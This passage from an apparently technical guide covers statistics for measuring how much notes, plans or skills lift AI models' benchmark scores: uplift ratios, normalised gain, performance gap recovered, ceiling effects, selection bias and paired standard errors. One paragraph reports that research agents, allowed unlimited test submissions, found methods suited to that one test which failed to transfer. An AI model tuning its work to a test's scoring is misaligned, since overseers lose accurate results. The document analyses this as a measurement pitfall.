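*MetaKernelBench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models benefit from their own notes. The tasks are to write *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor and have to be correct and fast. Each of the 74 problems comes in two versions that differ only in the programming language, CuTe DSL or TIRx.

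Six models first attempted every version alone. As they worked, they kept notes on what they had learned about the problem, but were told to leave out code. A fresh session of the same model then attempted the problem in the other language, with the notes as its only extra input. The baseline was the same model's attempt in that language without the notes. Chen and colleagues passed on the notes whether or not the first attempt had succeeded. Every attempt was limited to 40 minutes and ten test submissions.

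The experiment measures gains in speed, so its results are not percentage points. If a program takes 10 milliseconds without notes and 8 with them, the ratio is 10/8, or 1.25. If the model produces a correct program only with the notes, the comparison scores 4, and if it does so only without them, 1/4. Ratios between two correct programs also cannot go beyond these limits, and two failures score 1. For n comparisons with ratios r₁ to rₙ, the *lift* is the geometric mean of the ratios minus 1:

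lift = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n) − 1

With this average, one program that runs twice as fast and another that runs half as fast cancel out.

| Model | Notes from CuTe DSL, used in TIRx | Notes from TIRx, used in CuTe DSL |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −19.1% | −0.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +2.3% | +18.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | +4.7% | −2.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +14.3% | +11.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | +6.7% | +17.9% |
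| GPT-5.6 Sol | +8.7% | +29.3% |

Four models gained on average in both directions, but notes often made individual results worse. Chen and colleagues count a comparison as helped if the ratio is at least 1.25 and as harmed if it is 0.8 or less. Of 888 comparisons, the notes helped in 277 and harmed in 223. GPT-5.6 Sol, in the direction with the largest lift, still did markedly worse with notes on about one problem in five. Its lift in the other direction was 8.7%, which came entirely from ten problems of one type. On the other 64 problems, its lift was −1.1%. Qwen3.8-Flash produced no notes for 43 of its 148 comparisons, and these were scored as no change, so its lifts are probably too close to zero.

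Notes from an attempt that was better than the baseline helped 71% of the time, while notes from a worse attempt did harm 54% of the time. On one problem, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found a fast design in TIRx, and its notes led it to a faster program in CuTe DSL too. When the notes went from CuTe DSL to TIRx instead, they came from a weaker attempt and suggested that the kernel was not limiting the speed. The model relied on this claim in its new TIRx attempt, never tried the fast design and ended up with a slower program than the baseline.

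Luck could explain part of this pattern, because a new attempt will usually beat an unusually bad baseline even without notes. But when notes helped in one direction, notes in the other direction hurt in 41.5% of cases and helped in only 23.1%. If the notes had no effect, performance in the other direction should get worse about as often as it improves.

Each attempt had a 40-minute budget, but the arm with notes had up to 80 minutes of work behind it because the notes were written in a separate attempt, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A matched baseline would give the model 80 minutes without notes, or two attempts from which it keeps the faster correct program. Without such an arm, the positive lifts do not show that writing notes is a good use of the extra time. Each figure also comes from single attempts, which makes the smaller lifts less reliable.

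MetaKernelBench measures only self-assistance because the same model always wrote and used the notes, so it cannot separate a model's skill at writing notes from its skill at using them. To measure the uplift from an assistant, an experimenter could keep the problems and budgets, replace the notes with another model's, and use the existing self-assistance arm as the baseline.

### Another assistant, or the assistant alone

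Comparing two assistants shows whether the choice of assistant matters. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues described earlier, plans from GPT-5.6-Sol raised Qwen3-4B's score by 25.5 points, and plans from DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised it by 18.1. Either assistant therefore provided most of the gain, and GPT-5.6-Sol's advantage was 7.4 points. Both assistants need the same instructions, file access and limit on the length of their advice. The experimenter should also choose the second assistant before seeing any results, because a weak one chosen afterwards could make almost any assistant look good.

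The last comparison is with the assistant doing the tasks alone, in the same harness and with the same tools as the reference model. In the invented example, the assistant alone passes 62 tasks, 7 more than the pair. The advice still helps the reference model, but a developer who only wants the most tasks done should give them to the assistant. The pair makes sense if it is sufficiently cheaper, or if the assistant cannot do the work itself, perhaps because only the reference model may open the customer's files.

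If the assistant passed only 30 tasks alone, the pair's 55 would beat the reference model's score by 15 points and the assistant's by 25. The developer would still need the equal-computation arm to know whether the two models complement each other or whether the reference model just needed more time.

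## How is the uplift expressed as a number, and what happens near the top or bottom of the scale?

An experimenter can combine the assisted and unassisted scores into a measure of how much the help added in several ways, and the choice can decide which model appears to have gained more. In the SkillsBench results of Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 51.5% to 67.3% with skills, and that of MiniMax M2.7, a weaker model, rose from 18.1% to 34.9%, both in the OpenHands harness. In the formulas below, U is the unassisted pass rate and A the assisted one, written as fractions, so 51.5% is 0.515.

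| Measure | Formula | GPT-5.5 | MiniMax M2.7 | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | A − U | +15.8 | +16.8 | MiniMax M2.7 |
| Ratio of pass rates | A / U | 1.31 | 1.93 | MiniMax M2.7 |
| Odds ratio | [A / (1 − A)] / [U / (1 − U)] | 1.9 | 2.4 | MiniMax M2.7 |
| Normalised gain | (A − U) / (1 − U) | 32.6% | 20.5% | GPT-5.5 |

### Points, ratios and odds

The difference in points gives the number of extra tasks passed. Out of 1,000 similar tasks, GPT-5.5 would pass about 158 more with skills and MiniMax M2.7 about 168 more. A developer who wants to know how much more work will get done needs this number. By this measure the two models are practically tied, since chance could easily produce a one-point gap. But points treat every part of the scale alike. A rise from 45% to 55% and a rise from 89% to 99% are both 10 points, but the second removes ten of every eleven failures.

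The ratio of pass rates is useful to a developer who pays for each attempt. If the pass rate doubles, the average number of attempts per success halves, although the cost of the help reduces the saving.

On hard tasks, the ratio can depend on a single run. In one SkillsBench task, the pass rate across all the models rose from 1.9% to 94.4%, a ratio of about 50. The 1.9% was one pass in 54 runs. A second pass would have cut the ratio to about 25, and with no passes the formula would have divided by zero. This happened in a task on detecting network intrusions, where the pass rate rose from 0% to 81.5%.

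The ranking can also reverse if the experimenter counts failures instead of passes. MiniMax M2.7's pass rate nearly doubled, while GPT-5.5's rose by less than a third. But GPT-5.5's failure rate fell by about 33%, from 48.5% to 32.7%, and MiniMax M2.7's by about 21%, from 81.9% to 65.1%.

The odds ratio avoids this reversal. The *odds* of passing are the number of passes per failure. With skills, GPT-5.5 went from 1.06 passes per failure to 2.06, and MiniMax M2.7 went from 0.22 to 0.54. Counting failures per pass inverts both odds ratios, so MiniMax M2.7 still shows the larger improvement. An odds ratio of 2 is easy to misread as a doubled pass rate, but it raises a pass rate of 50% only to 67%. The odds ratio has no finite value when the assisted arm passes everything or the unassisted arm passes nothing.

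Another difficulty is that an odds ratio calculated from average pass rates can understate the effect on individual tasks. Suppose help multiplies the odds of passing by 4 on every task. The pass rate rises from 80% to 94% on the easy half of the tasks and from 20% to 50% on the hard half. Overall, it rises from 50% to 72%, an odds ratio of only 2.6. Two benchmarks with different mixes of easy and hard tasks can also give different odds ratios for the same help.

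### Normalised gain

Normalised gain comes from research on physics teaching. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected the results of basic concept tests taken by 6,542 students at the start and end of 62 introductory mechanics courses. A class that started at 70% could gain at most 30 points, while a class that started at 20% could gain 80. Hake therefore divided each class's average gain by the largest gain it could have made. The 14 traditional courses had an average normalised gain of 0.23, and the 48 courses that made substantial use of discussion and hands-on work had an average of 0.48.

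On pass/fail tasks, normalised gain is the net share of a model's failures that the help removes, so GPT-5.5's 32.6% matches the fall in its failure rate. The measure is useful when failures cost money, for example when a person has to redo every failed task by hand.

Hake found that classes with higher starting scores tended to gain fewer points, with a correlation of −0.49 on a scale from −1 to 1. Normalised gain was almost unrelated to the starting score, with a correlation of 0.02. Hake concluded that normalised gain allows fair comparisons between classes that start at different levels.

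Later data did not show the same pattern. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) examined 89 science and mathematics courses with 4,551 students. Raw gain barely correlated with the starting score (0.11), while normalised gain was clearly higher in classes that started higher (0.43). Dividing by the remaining room had introduced a dependence on the starting score. The choice of measure also affected comparisons between men and women. Men started with higher scores in 41 of 43 courses. They gained more than women in 33 of the 43 by normalised gain, but in 22 by Cohen's d, which divides the average gain by the spread of the scores.

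Nissen and colleagues conclude that normalised gain is biased in favour of groups with high starting scores. They treat Cohen's d as the fairer measure, though test scores alone cannot establish which students learned more. Still, their result undermines the idea that normalised gain generally treats high and low starters equally. Cohen's d is not an obvious replacement for measuring uplift, because it divides by the spread of scores, which for pass/fail results depends on the pass rate.

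The SkillsBench scores don't show clearly whether normalised gain is independent of a model's unassisted score. Across the 18 combinations of model and harness, the unassisted score has a correlation of about −0.03 with the gain in points and 0.32 with normalised gain, which resembles the pattern Nissen and colleagues reported. Without the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the correlations are about −0.33 and 0.10, which is closer to Hake's pattern. An experimenter who uses normalised gain to compare models with different baselines should check for this correlation instead of assuming that the formula has removed it.

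The order of averaging also matters. Li and colleagues calculate the normalised gain for each of the 18 combinations and then average, which gives 25.5%. Applying the formula to the two average pass rates gives 25.1%. The difference is negligible here, but averaging normalised gains over single tasks can be very misleading. Suppose help raises the pass rate on one task from 10% to 50% and lowers it on another from 90% to 50%. The average uplift is zero, but the normalised gains are +0.44 and −4, which average −1.8. For a task with a perfect baseline, the normalised gain is undefined because the formula divides by the remaining room, which is zero.

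As Nissen and colleagues explain, Marx and Cummings proposed a variant called *normalised change* to deal with this. It divides a gain by the room above the baseline and a loss by the room below it, so every value lies between −1 and +1. In the example, the two changes become +0.44 and −0.44, which cancel. For most purposes, it is simpler to average the pass rates first and calculate normalised gain once.

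### Performance gap recovered

Normalised gain compares the improvement with a perfect score, which may be out of reach. *Performance gap recovered* (PGR) instead uses another model's score as the upper limit. It comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study of how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the study, a weak model stood in for the human supervisor.

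The researchers first trained the weak model on correct answers and recorded its score. They had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a stronger model on those labels. Finally, they trained the stronger model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. PGR is the share of the gap that training on weak labels closes:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

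When researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was typically about 50% on language tasks. Adding a term to the training objective that encouraged confident predictions raised PGR to nearly 80%.

This method retrains the stronger model, but the same kind of ratio can describe advice:

PGR for advice = (assisted score − reference model alone) / (assistant alone − reference model alone)

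PGR is the share of the assistant's lead over the reference model that the reference model gains from the advice. It equals normalised gain if the assistant alone has a perfect score. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B plans from several assistants. Without a plan, Qwen3-4B solved 24.57% of the problems.

| Assistant | Assistant alone | Qwen3-4B with its plans | Uplift (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
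| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.71% | 50.10% | +25.5 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.71% | 42.67% | +18.1 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.14% | 40.95% | +16.4 | 40% |

GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed on the same share of their lead, so the larger uplift from GPT-5.6-Sol corresponds to its higher score when working alone. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solves almost as many problems as GPT-5.6-Sol, but its plans passed on much less of its ability to Qwen3-4B. A developer trying to improve an assistant's explanations might therefore look at PGR, but uplift is the better measure for choosing an assistant, because an assistant can have a high PGR simply because its lead is small.

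When the help is advice, the two models together can score higher than the assistant does alone, which puts the PGR above 100%. In Liu's experiment, GPT-5-mini alone resolved 101 of 200 software issues, Sonnet alone resolved 120, and the pair resolved 124. The PGR is therefore (124 − 101) / (120 − 101), or 121%, although the pair's four-issue lead over Sonnet could be luck.

PGR becomes unreliable when the two models' solo scores are close. Suppose the reference model scores 60% alone and 62% with the assistant's help, and the assistant scores 64% alone. The help recovers 2 of the 4 points between the models, so PGR is 50%. If the 62% is off by one point, PGR becomes 25% or 75%. If the 64% is off by one point, PGR becomes 67% or 40%. PGR is undefined when the two models have the same solo score.

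In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) trained Llama3-8B on labels from weaker models. On school mathematics, it scored 9.2%, compared with 11.6% for the weak model and 12.6% for the upper comparison. On ethics questions, with a different weak model, it scored 60.5%, compared with 79.0% and 86.5%. Llama3-8B fell 2.4 points below the weak model on mathematics and 18.5 points below on ethics, yet PGR was almost the same, at −2.43 and −2.44, because the gap between the weak model and the upper comparison was only 1 point on mathematics but 7.5 points on ethics.

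In two other comparisons, the weak model scored higher than the supposed upper limit, and Guo and Yang rightly left PGR blank. On a test of common sense, the weak model scored 89.4% and the supposed limit was 89.1%. One training method reached 90.0%, better than both, yet its PGR would be −200%. Another fell to 86.6%, and its PGR would be about +930%.

The same reversal occurs when a weaker model advises a stronger one. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 65.71% alone and 60.00% with plans from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 53.71% alone. The advice lowered the score by 5.7 points, but PGR is +48% because the numerator and denominator are both negative. The original formula of Burns and colleagues also gives a positive result, +52%, because it starts from the weaker model's score. PGR for advice therefore makes sense only when the assistant is clearly better at the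 tasks than the reference model.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) introduces the *outperforming ratio*, a measure for weak-to-strong training that comes closer to uplift. The ratio compares a strong model trained on weak labels with the same model trained on a limited number of correct ones. It divides the error of the model trained on correct labels by the error of the model trained on weak labels, after subtracting from each the error that no model could avoid. If the ratio is below 1, the developer would do better to use the correct labels without the weak model, even if PGR is positive.

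Researchers who use PGR often choose models with a wide gap between their scores. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues picked two models with substantially different scores and made sure that the weaker one did better than random guessing. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) instead relies on plain accuracy for the details, because the differences in PGR between its several weak models gave no meaningful insight.

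The pass rate in every arm is the most useful thing to publish, whatever other measure an experimenter chooses, because readers can calculate all of these measures from the pass rates but cannot recover the pass rates from an odds ratio or a PGR alone. The difference in points should come next, since it is the hardest to misunderstand. Li and colleagues likewise advise reading normalised gain beside the difference in points.

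### Ceilings and floors

A pass rate cannot rise above 100% or fall below 0%. Near the top, even excellent help can raise it only slightly, which is called a *ceiling effect*. Near the bottom, harmful help can lower it only slightly, which is called a *floor effect*. Good help may also leave a low pass rate unchanged if it improves the work but not enough to pass.

The same odds ratio produces a much smaller gain in percentage points when the starting pass rate is near 0% or 100%. An odds ratio of 2 raises a pass rate of 50% to 66.7%, a gain of 16.7 points, but it raises 2% only to 3.9% and 98% only to 99.0%, gains of 1.9 points and 1.0 point. Measured in points, useful help could therefore look almost worthless on a benchmark made up mostly of very easy and very hard tasks.

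Zhang and Long measured how often SkillsBench results reach these limits. They grouped runs into cells, each covering one model and harness on one task, with up to three runs per arm. They compared the average score with skills to the average without them.

| Score without skills | Cells | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 823 | 0 | 458 | 365 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 339 | 103 | 54 | 182 |
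| 1 | 259 | 66 | 193 | 0 |
| All | 1,421 | 169 | 705 | 547 |

In 823 cells, or 58%, the model failed every run without skills, so its score could not fall. In another 259, or 18%, it had a perfect score without them, so its score could not rise. Only 339 cells, fewer than a quarter, had scores that could move in either direction.

This affects the help and harm rates. The score fell in 169 of 1,421 cells, a harm rate of 12%, but it could have fallen in only 598 of them, and among those the rate was 28%. Similarly, the score rose in 38% of all cells and in 47% of those where it could rise. Chance inflates all four percentages. The 12% describes this collection of tasks, while the 28% is a better guide to work that the model can already do at least some of the time.

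A model that scores zero on three runs may still be able to do the task. A model with a 20% chance of passing will fail three runs in a row about half the time. If harmful skills lowered that chance to 5%, the score could be zero both with and without them. More runs per task would raise some of these scores above zero, but would not help with tasks the model cannot do.

Ceilings become more common as models improve. Zhang and Long compared two batches of runs, with stronger models in the later one. The average score without skills rose from 26.7% in the earlier batch to 31.7% in the later one. The share of cells with a perfect baseline rose from 13.6% to 20.5%, and the average uplift fell from 22.0 to 17.0 points.

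Lack of room near the top of the scale probably explains only part of this fall, which Zhang and Long describe as a boundary effect. Dividing each uplift by the room above its baseline gives a normalised gain of about 30% for the earlier batch and 25% for the later, so the later models also gained a smaller share of the available room. Comparing the batches cannot isolate the effect of the ceiling, because they differed in other ways. Most of the later runs used OpenHands, while the earlier ones used Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and the earlier batch excluded runs that timed out.

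### Making more room on the scale

Partial credit is the most direct way to detect improvement near the floor. If a task has ten checks, a model that goes from passing two to seven has improved, although pass/fail grading scores both attempts as zero. Partial credit only helps if the checks measure meaningful progress. A program that passes nine checks may still be useless to a customer if the one it fails is whether it starts. An experimenter can use partial credit to see where the help has an effect and still report the pass rate as the main result.

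Even when a benchmark allows partial scores, few runs may receive them. The SkillsBench records contain scores between 0 and 1, but 95% of the 7,554 runs that Zhang and Long analysed scored exactly 0 or 1. To get much benefit from partial credit, a benchmark's designers would have to build tasks with stages that the grader can check independently.

Harder tasks leave more room for scores to rise, but they can also put more results at the bottom of the scale. In SkillsBench, 58% of cells already have a baseline of zero, so adding harder tasks would worsen the floor effect for most of the models. A better approach is to test candidate tasks on the reference model first and choose many that it passes about 20% to 80% of the time. The resulting uplift describes tasks of medium difficulty, so a developer whose everyday work is much easier should expect a different uplift.

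*Item response models*, which test designers use for school examinations, estimate a model's ability and each task's difficulty on a common scale. A simple version for uplift is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty + δ × h

Here p is the chance of passing, h is 1 with help and 0 without it, and δ (delta) is the effect of the help. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so help multiplies the odds of passing by e^δ on every task. Such a model can make results from easy and hard task sets comparable, because it estimates difficulty separately from the effect of help. It also avoids the averaging problem with odds ratios.

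The assumption that help multiplies the odds equally on every task is often badly wrong. On the SkillsBench task about flood risks, skills raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 68.5%, an odds ratio of about 112. On other tasks, skills had no effect. An experimenter can estimate a separate δ for each type of task, but that takes many more runs. In 651 of the 1,421 cells in the audit, the reference model scored zero in both arms or perfectly in both, so those cells provide almost no evidence about δ for that model and task.

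Reporting uplift by baseline difficulty requires fewer assumptions. The experimenter groups the tasks, for example into those the model passes rarely, sometimes and usually, and gives the uplift for each group. Zhang and Long similarly grouped tasks to check whether oddities in skill folders made skills harmful. These oddities included leftover placeholder folders and instructions that recommended a different algorithm from the official solution. The score fell in 20.9% of cells for the nine tasks with such oddities, compared with 10.9% for the other tasks.

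These data are not good evidence that the oddities raise the risk of harm. The risk appeared to be twice as high in the nine tasks with oddities, but those tasks also had much higher scores without skills (47.5%, against 28.2% for the rest), so they had more room to fall. Among cells that scored above zero without skills, the rates of harm were 32.6% for the nine tasks and 27.5% for the rest, a difference of 5.1 points with a 95% confidence interval from −6.1 to +18.5.

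### Choosing tasks before scoring them

Selecting tasks that a model failed without help, to leave room for improvement, can create a false uplift. Suppose a model passes each of 100 tasks half the time, and help makes no difference. An experimenter runs the model once without help, and it fails 50 tasks. The experimenter keeps only those 50, because the others seem to leave no room for improvement, and runs them again with help. The model passes 25. The unassisted score on the selected tasks is 0% and the assisted score is 50%, so the help appears to add 50 percentage points even though it had no effect.

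Bad luck partly determined which 50 tasks were selected, so the model would pass about 25 of them if the experimenter ran them again without help. The experimenter can still use a first set of unassisted runs to select tasks, as long as they discard those runs and measure performance with and without help in new ones. The same precaution applies to grouping tasks by baseline difficulty. New runs remove the effect of luck, but not other biases in how the tasks were selected. For example, SkillsBench accepted only tasks that were easier with skills, so its uplift is probably still higher than it would be on randomly selected jobs.

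Zhang and Long found this kind of error in rules for deciding when to use skills. One rule loads a skill only if the model's unassisted score on the task is below 80%. When they applied it to the recorded runs, it seemed to score 2.9 points higher than always loading skills. When they randomly shuffled the "with skills" and "without skills" labels within each cell, which removes any real effect of the skills, the rule still seemed to gain 4.5 points. On runs they had not used for the decision, the gain was 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to +0.9.

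The false gain arises because the same lucky runs are used both to choose whether to load the skill and to score that choice. Suppose the model passes a task 70% of the time with or without the skill. It will pass three unassisted runs in a row about 34% of the time. When that happens, the skill is not loaded and the rule's score for the task is the recorded 100%, although a new run would still pass only 70% of the time. On average, this adds about 10 points on such a task even though the model does no better.

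### How quickly a task set fills up

Even on a well-chosen set of tasks, scores can quickly approach the top of the scale. Wen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find better ways to train a strong model from a weak model's labels. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, with success measured by PGR. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work. That left a gap of 0.03 to the upper comparison score, too little to distinguish a good new method from a slightly better one.

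The underlying problem was far from solved. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which made it easier to find methods that suited this particular test. One of their methods had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. When Wen and colleagues tried it in Anthropic's own training system with the larger model Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was small enough to be random variation.

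SkillsBench still has more room. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands passes 51.5% of the tasks without skills, so help could add up to 48.5 points. But a new version of a model can score much higher without skills, which leaves less room for them to help. MiniMax M2.7 passes 18.1% of the tasks alone and its successor, M3, passes 29.7%, a rise of 11.6 points. That is more than two thirds of what M2.7 gained from skills. M3 still had plenty of room and gained 23.3 points from skills. A future model that passes 90% alone could gain at most 10 points, well below today's average gain of 16.6.

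Benchmark designers can prepare for this by keeping harder tasks in reserve and adding them before the baseline gets close to the top. The experimenter then has to run both arms again on the new set, because the old uplift applies only to the old tasks. To compare the new results with earlier ones, the experimenter can keep some of the old tasks and report the uplift on them separately.

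## How is a real uplift told apart from noise?

An experimenter who repeats a comparison rarely gets the same uplift. One reason is that the reference model can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. If the experimenter also picks new tasks, the uplift can change because the new set has a different mix of easy and hard tasks, and because the help suits some tasks better than others.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran three coding models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each setting. The highest and lowest scores for a setting were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 21.4% in one run and 26.4% in another. If an experimenter had added a useless plan before the higher-scoring run, the plan would have appeared to raise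 the score by 5 points.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread in these experiments, and it lowered one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against using the temperature to control noise. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can turn random variation between runs into fixed differences between tasks, which extra runs cannot average out.

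The choice of tasks affects a model's score even if the model always gives the same answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Either score could easily move by 5 with another 100 questions of the same kind, so a lead of two means little. The problem is worse on small benchmarks such as AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, where a single answer moves the score by more than three percentage points (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*).

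### These tasks, or tasks like them

Whether the choice of tasks counts as noise depends on what the experimenter wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from *generalised accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

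The uncertainty in an uplift estimate depends on which tasks the estimate is meant to cover. A company with 200 old contracts to sort, and no more coming, wants to know the uplift on those 200, so only run-to-run variation makes its estimate uncertain. A company that receives new contracts every week wants to know the uplift on contracts like the ones it tested, so its margin of error also has to allow for the choice of tasks.

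According to NIST's summary *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Likewise, an uplift can be well established for one set of tasks but uncertain for another. Most claims about uplift concern future tasks, so the calculations below allow for both sources of chance unless otherwise noted. Even then, the margin of error covers only tasks chosen in the same way as the tested ones.

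### Comparing the arms task by task

Both arms use the same tasks, and this makes the uplift more precise than the two pass rates suggest. Let A be the result on a task with help and B the result without it, each worth 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The *variance* of A measures how widely the results are spread around their average. For pass/fail results it is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The variance of the difference is:

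Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

This follows from the formula (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, applied to each result's distance from its average and then averaged over the tasks. The *covariance*, Cov(A, B), is positive when A and B tend to be high or low on the same tasks. It is normally positive, because a task that is hard without help is usually still fairly hard with it. Subtracting one arm's result from the other's removes the variance they share.

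The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For n tasks, it is √(Var(A − B) / n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the earlier example with 200 tasks, the model passed 57.5% of the tasks with help and 47.5% without, including 40% that it passed in both arms. The covariance of A and B is therefore 0.40 − 0.575 × 0.475, or 0.127.

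| | Ignoring the pairing | Using the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Var(A) + Var(B) | 0.494 | 0.494 |
| 2 Cov(A, B) | not subtracted | 0.254 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.494 | 0.240 |
| Standard error (points) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 95% interval for the 10-point uplift | 0.3 to 19.7 | 3.2 to 16.8 |

An experimenter who ignored the pairing would need about 410 tasks to match the precision that pairing gives with 200. For pass/fail results with one run per arm, a quicker way to calculate the variance of the difference is to add the help rate and the harm rate, then subtract the square of the uplift. Here, that again gives 0.175 + 0.075 − 0.10² = 0.240.

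Pairing removes only the variation that the arms share. Luck in the individual runs remains because, as Miller explains, the random part of one run is independent of the random part of another. Wang shows how much averaging over repeated runs can improve on pairing alone, using models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

| Method | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
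|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Many papers publish only two pass rates, which are not enough to calculate the covariance. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score, √(p(1 − p) / n), which can serve as a rule of thumb in these cases. For the repair plans that Thangarajah and colleagues tested on 500 issues, the rule gives a standard error of about 2.2 points. Their 15-point uplift is nearly seven times that, so luck is not a plausible explanation. In Liu's experiment with 200 issues, the standard error is about 3.5 points. The 11.5-point uplift over GPT-5-mini is more than three times that, while the pair's 2-point lead over Sonnet is well within the noise. Wang derived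 the rule from pairs of different models, so it is only approximate for one model with and without help.

The baseline also has to come from the same experiment as the assisted score. Dong and colleagues list four scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The scores range from 40.2% to 65.2% depending on who ran the test. A 25-point gap on the same 198 questions is much too large to be chance variation between runs, so the set-ups must have differed.

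### More runs or more tasks

With k runs per task in each arm, Miller's formula for the standard error becomes:

standard error = √[(ω² + σ_A²/k + σ_B²/k) / n]

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the average run-to-run variances with and without help, and extra runs shrink the terms containing them. Extra runs do not reduce ω², the variance across tasks in the true effect of help. If help raised every task's chance of passing by the same amount, ω² would be zero. It is large when help greatly raises the chance of passing some tasks and does nothing for others.

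To estimate the uplift on the exact tasks tested, the experimenter leaves out ω². The table uses values from one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, ω² = 1/9 and both run-to-run variances equal to 1/6.

| Runs per task in each arm | Standard error for these tasks (points) | Standard error for tasks like them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.4 |

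For tasks like those tested, the first few extra runs of each task give most of the benefit. If suitable tasks are plentiful, it is better to spend the budget on new tasks than on repeat runs. With the same variances, running 1,000 tasks once in each arm gives a standard error of 2.1 points, while running 100 tasks ten times gives 3.8. But a good task can take an expert days to write and check, whereas another run needs only computer time.

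Wang found that run-to-run noise is usually larger than task noise once the comparison is paired. In one comparison of two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, it was about six times as large. This suggests that repeated runs are often worthwhile, though this may be less true for uplift, because help can affect tasks very unevenly. In SkillsBench, skills greatly improved results on the flood-risk task but changed nothing on many others. That unevenness makes ω² large, and only adding tasks will reduce its contribution.

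Extra runs and extra tasks don't remove noise from a part of the set-up that stays the same, such as the harness. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and split the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the task, the harness and their combinations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the rankings was 0.94 or above for fixed pairs of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone, because a model that does well in one harness may do worse in another. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.1. A narrow interval for uplift measured in one harness therefore applies only to that harness, and only tests in other harnesses can show whether the uplift holds more generally.

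Using a model as the grader causes a similar problem. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones that accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. With more data, the ordinary confidence intervals became narrower but missed the true value more often. A judge's strictness largely cancels out of the uplift if it applies equally to both arms, but a preference for the style of advised answers biases the uplift however many tasks there are.

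### Tasks that belong together

The formulas so far assume that each task provides independent evidence. Suppose the 200 tasks in the example are ten bugs from each of 20 software projects. If the assistant understands a project well, its plans may help with all ten bugs from that project, so these tasks provide less evidence than 200 unrelated ones would.

A *clustered* standard error allows for this. The experimenter takes each task's difference between the arms, subtracts the average uplift, and adds up the results within each project. The rest of the calculation squares the project totals, adds them, takes the square root and divides by the number of tasks:

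clustered standard error = (1/n) × √[Σ (project total)²]

When the differences on tasks from the same project are correlated, their deviations tend to add up instead of cancelling. A correlation of just 0.2 between the differences on two bugs from the same project raises the standard error in the example from 3.5 points to about 5.8. The 95% interval for the uplift then runs from about −1 to +21 points. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment no longer shows that the help worked.

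Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one on DROP, which has many questions about each of 588 passages. It was nearly twice as large on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and 10% larger on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage.

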